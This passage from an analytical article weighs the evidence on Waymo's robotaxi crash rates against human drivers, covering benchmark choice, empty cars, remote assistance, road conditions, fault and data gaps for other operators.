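For injury crashes alone, Waymo's study found a rate 82% lower for its cars than for human drivers, and the Institute's study found one 81% lower. Waymo's rates are more than twice as high for both cars and people, at 0.67 and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.28 and 1.49 in the Institute's study. The agreement between the percentages supports the methods more than the data, because both studies use the same federal reports and Waymo's own mileage.

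San Francisco is the main exception. Waymo estimates that human drivers on its routes there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's figure for human drivers in the area is 1.27. Correcting the Institute's figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9, but Waymo's estimate is still 3.6 times as high. Location probably explains most of the remaining gap, since Waymo's cars drive mainly in dense city districts and the Institute's average includes quieter places around the bay.

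The choice of benchmark affects the result considerably. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% fewer than Waymo's own benchmark, 64% fewer than the Institute's corrected benchmark, and 47% fewer than its uncorrected one. The city accounts for less than a third of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes Waymo expects from human drivers. Using the corrected Institute figure there and Waymo's own benchmarks elsewhere would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 71%. Some adjustment for location is clearly right, so 71% is probably too low, but outside researchers should carefully check an adjustment this large.

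The 35% reduction the Institute found for all crashes in San Francisco may be an underestimate for a different reason. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable, and the data give this some support. Among human drivers, 53% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles, which has the same damage threshold. San Francisco's records may therefore be missing more minor crashes, which would make its human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the Institute's figures imply a reduction of 76%.

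### The company's own data

Zipper argued in 2026 that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than people. Perez (2026) also expressed doubts in *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record*, reporting in October that Waymo's record was improving but that there were caveats. One obvious caveat is that Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies, although they published their data and methods, and independent reviewers assessed several of the papers before publication. The Institute's later study, written by people who do not work for Waymo, reached much the same conclusion about injuries.

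Outside researchers still depend on Waymo for some information, including its mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to report. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the company would have to have overstated its miles by a factor of three to produce the Institute's 68% reduction. An error or deception that large seems unlikely, but an inexpensive audit could rule it out.

The crash records also depend on how companies describe each crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the federal crash reports from all US operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the companies' descriptions. People may read more carefully than the model did, but the Institute's researchers also had to rely on these descriptions for many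 of their judgements. Waymo's main comparison largely avoids this problem because it uses recorded injuries and airbag deployments, and it uses police reports to confirm which injuries were serious.

*Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), a November podcast episode from the US advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, reports critics' claims that Waymo's statistics leave out crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and rely on outdated versions of its cars. The first claim is wrong about injuries, since Waymo publishes separate figures for both groups. But Waymo does leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid it and falls. Police records leave out the same kind of crash for human-driven cars, so the comparison is fair, but it misses some of the harm that both kinds of driver cause. The second claim is partly right, because Waymo's total combines many versions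 and is a less reliable guide to the newest one.

### Empty cars and remote help

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, on its way to a passenger or a charging station. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the Institute counted. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its crashes hurt fewer people even if it drives no better.

Jang estimated how much empty cars lower the injury rate, using 167 of the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several operators. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes of empty cars and 44% of the crashes of occupied ones, or 28% overall. In comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles, the figure was 66%. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. This estimate is approximate because occupied robotaxis may drive on different routes and at different times from empty ones.

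If Waymo's cars had always carried someone, and their injury crashes had risen in the same proportion as in Jang's data (from 28% to 44% of crashes), their overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 72%. Using the less favourable San Francisco benchmark as well would lower it to 54%, so even under both pessimistic assumptions, Waymo's cars would have about half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

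Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbags have deployed in its own cars about 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven vehicles, a reduction of 95%. This is the best answer to the objection, because empty seats cannot explain the difference. Empty seats also have little effect on the Institute's 68% reduction, which includes crashes without injuries.

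Empty miles make a robotaxi trip less safe than the crash rate per mile suggests, because they add risk without carrying a passenger. If a fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 40% of its miles were empty, it would have 70% fewer per mile with a passenger (0.18 ÷ 0.6 = 0.30). This correction is fair only when a robotaxi replaces a private car, because taxis with human drivers also drive empty miles.

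The crash rate of a driverless car service reflects the whole service, including any crashes that remote assistants prevent or cause. Whether cars with such assistants are really driving themselves, which some critics dispute, therefore hardly matters to passengers and pedestrians. It matters more for predictions, because Waymo's past crash rate might no longer apply if it employed fewer assistants per car, or if another company copied its software but not its staffing. Researchers can't use the federal database to separate the effects of the software and the assistants, because it uses the same code for staff who steer a car remotely and staff who only advise it.

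### Easier roads

Driverless cars operate only where their makers allow them to, so they may avoid the most dangerous driving. Both Waymo and the Institute account for the largest difference, freeway driving, by leaving freeways out of the human figures, so neither comparison shows how Waymo's cars perform on freeways. The Center for Auto Safety's podcast reports that California has barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after incidents such as an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock.

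Even on ordinary streets, Waymo's cars and human drivers crashed in different conditions. In the Institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had no crashes on roads with limits above 45, where human drivers had about a fifth of theirs. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark, 41% compared with 27% for human drivers. These percentages don't show which conditions are more dangerous for Waymo, because nobody has published how many miles people and robotaxis drive in each.

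Slow city streets can be difficult to drive on. They have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians than quieter areas, and usually more crashes per mile, although crashes on faster roads are more severe. Waymo's adjustment for location therefore raises the human benchmark. The Institute found a large advantage even without adjusting for location within each urban area, so easy roads are unlikely to explain most of the difference in ordinary crashes. But the same percentages might not apply on fast rural roads or in snow.

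### The average driver and other people's mistakes

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's headline on the Institute's study called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh agrees that these drivers help explain the result. In an interview with Claims Journal (2026), he pointed out that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the Institute knows, don't speed.

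Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But we can make a rough comparison by assuming that every crash involves two cars and is the fault of exactly one driver. A driver who never caused a crash, but could not avoid other people's mistakes, would then have half as many crashes as the average driver. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than average, so they must have avoided some crashes that other people would have caused. This suggests that the cars do more than avoid drunkenness and distraction, but it doesn't prove that they are better than the best drivers, because real careful drivers also avoid some of these crashes.

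Waymo's figures also include crashes that its cars did nothing to cause. On 26 July 2026 in Los Angeles, a car hit and seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo had to report the crash, and its own method counts the worst injury to anyone in the sequence. The Machine Record also reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in September, when an SUV crossed three lanes of traffic and hit a Waymo head-on. The SUV's driver went to hospital with injuries reported as serious.

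If police reports confirm that both injuries were serious, the number of serious crashes in Waymo's record will rise from three to at least five. Human drivers would be expected to have had about 69 by the end of September, so five would still be a reduction of around 93%.

Counting every crash is the right way to measure how robotaxis affect a city, but it shows little about how often the car is to blame. The Institute's researchers thought Waymo's car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes they counted, and possibly to another 5. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them. Human drivers in general hit and are hit equally often in such crashes, because each one has one driver in front and one behind.

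The Institute's data do not suggest that Waymo's cars produced this ratio by braking so abruptly that other drivers kept hitting them. Its researchers found that people ran into Waymo's cars no more often than into one another's, and probably less often.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo publishes its mileage by city, a list of its crashes and the data behind its human benchmarks. According to Teoh and colleagues, other companies that operate highly automated vehicles publish little or no mileage data.

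The crash count for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, doesn't show whether its cars crash more often than human drivers, because the number of miles they drove is missing. The Institute counted 10 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. If the cars had driven 1 million miles, their crash rate would be about two and a half times that of human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. If they had driven 10 million, it would be 75% lower than the human rate.

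Tesla's published figures for miles between collisions cover its supervised system, so they do not show how safely the company's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel. The Center for Auto Safety's podcast mentions recent incidents involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. A list of incidents can reveal particular faults, but we also need to know how far the cars have driven to tell whether they crash more often than people do.

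Chinese companies such as Baidu run large robotaxi services, mostly in China, where the US reporting rules do not apply, so the American studies provide no evidence about their safety. To assess it, researchers would need more than a company's total rides or miles. They would also need a record of every crash above a stated severity and a benchmark for human drivers in the same Chinese cities.

Waymo's good record can't be assumed to apply to its competitors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco, covering about a million miles by Waymo and about three-quarters of a million by Cruise. Regulators had allowed both companies to run driverless cars there, but Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile.

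Without mileage data, researchers can still learn something by comparing the kinds of crashes that people and automated cars have. In Jang's study, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's, and these shares don't show how often the cars crash. A company whose cars had every kind of crash ten times as often as people do would have the same mix of crashes as people.

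### Data that would settle the question

The most useful change would be a federal rule requiring every operator to report its miles each month by city, by type of road, and by whether the car carried a human supervisor, a passenger or nobody. An independent auditor should check the totals against the vehicles' records. Operators should also report which software version the cars were using, so that researchers could see whether an update had made them less safe.

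Crash reports need consistent definitions. Waymo marks a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise marked its cars as having a remote one. Jang found that a researcher who selected only cars with no operator would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Tow-truck records are also misleading, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Each report should therefore give the reason for the tow.

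Better data on human drivers would help as much. Researchers need to know how many miles people drive at night, in rain and on roads with different speed limits. To compare driverless cars with sober drivers, they also need an estimate of how many miles people drive drunk. Police forces would have to record minor crashes more consistently before anyone could trust the difference between San Francisco and Phoenix.

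Crash analysis also needs to be timely, but the Institute's study appeared 19 months after its data ended in December 2024. The Institute's researchers say that reading every crash description is unsustainable as fleets grow, and its president, David Harkey, said that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. If crash reports used the same thresholds for human drivers and driverless cars, a computer could calculate the crash rates every month.

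Companies can show that their cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers without first driving enormous distances. If an operator's cars really had half as many reportable crashes per mile as the human drivers in the Institute's study, it would have about an 80% chance of demonstrating an advantage after 6 million miles, by the usual statistical standards. Waymo drives that far in less than two weeks.
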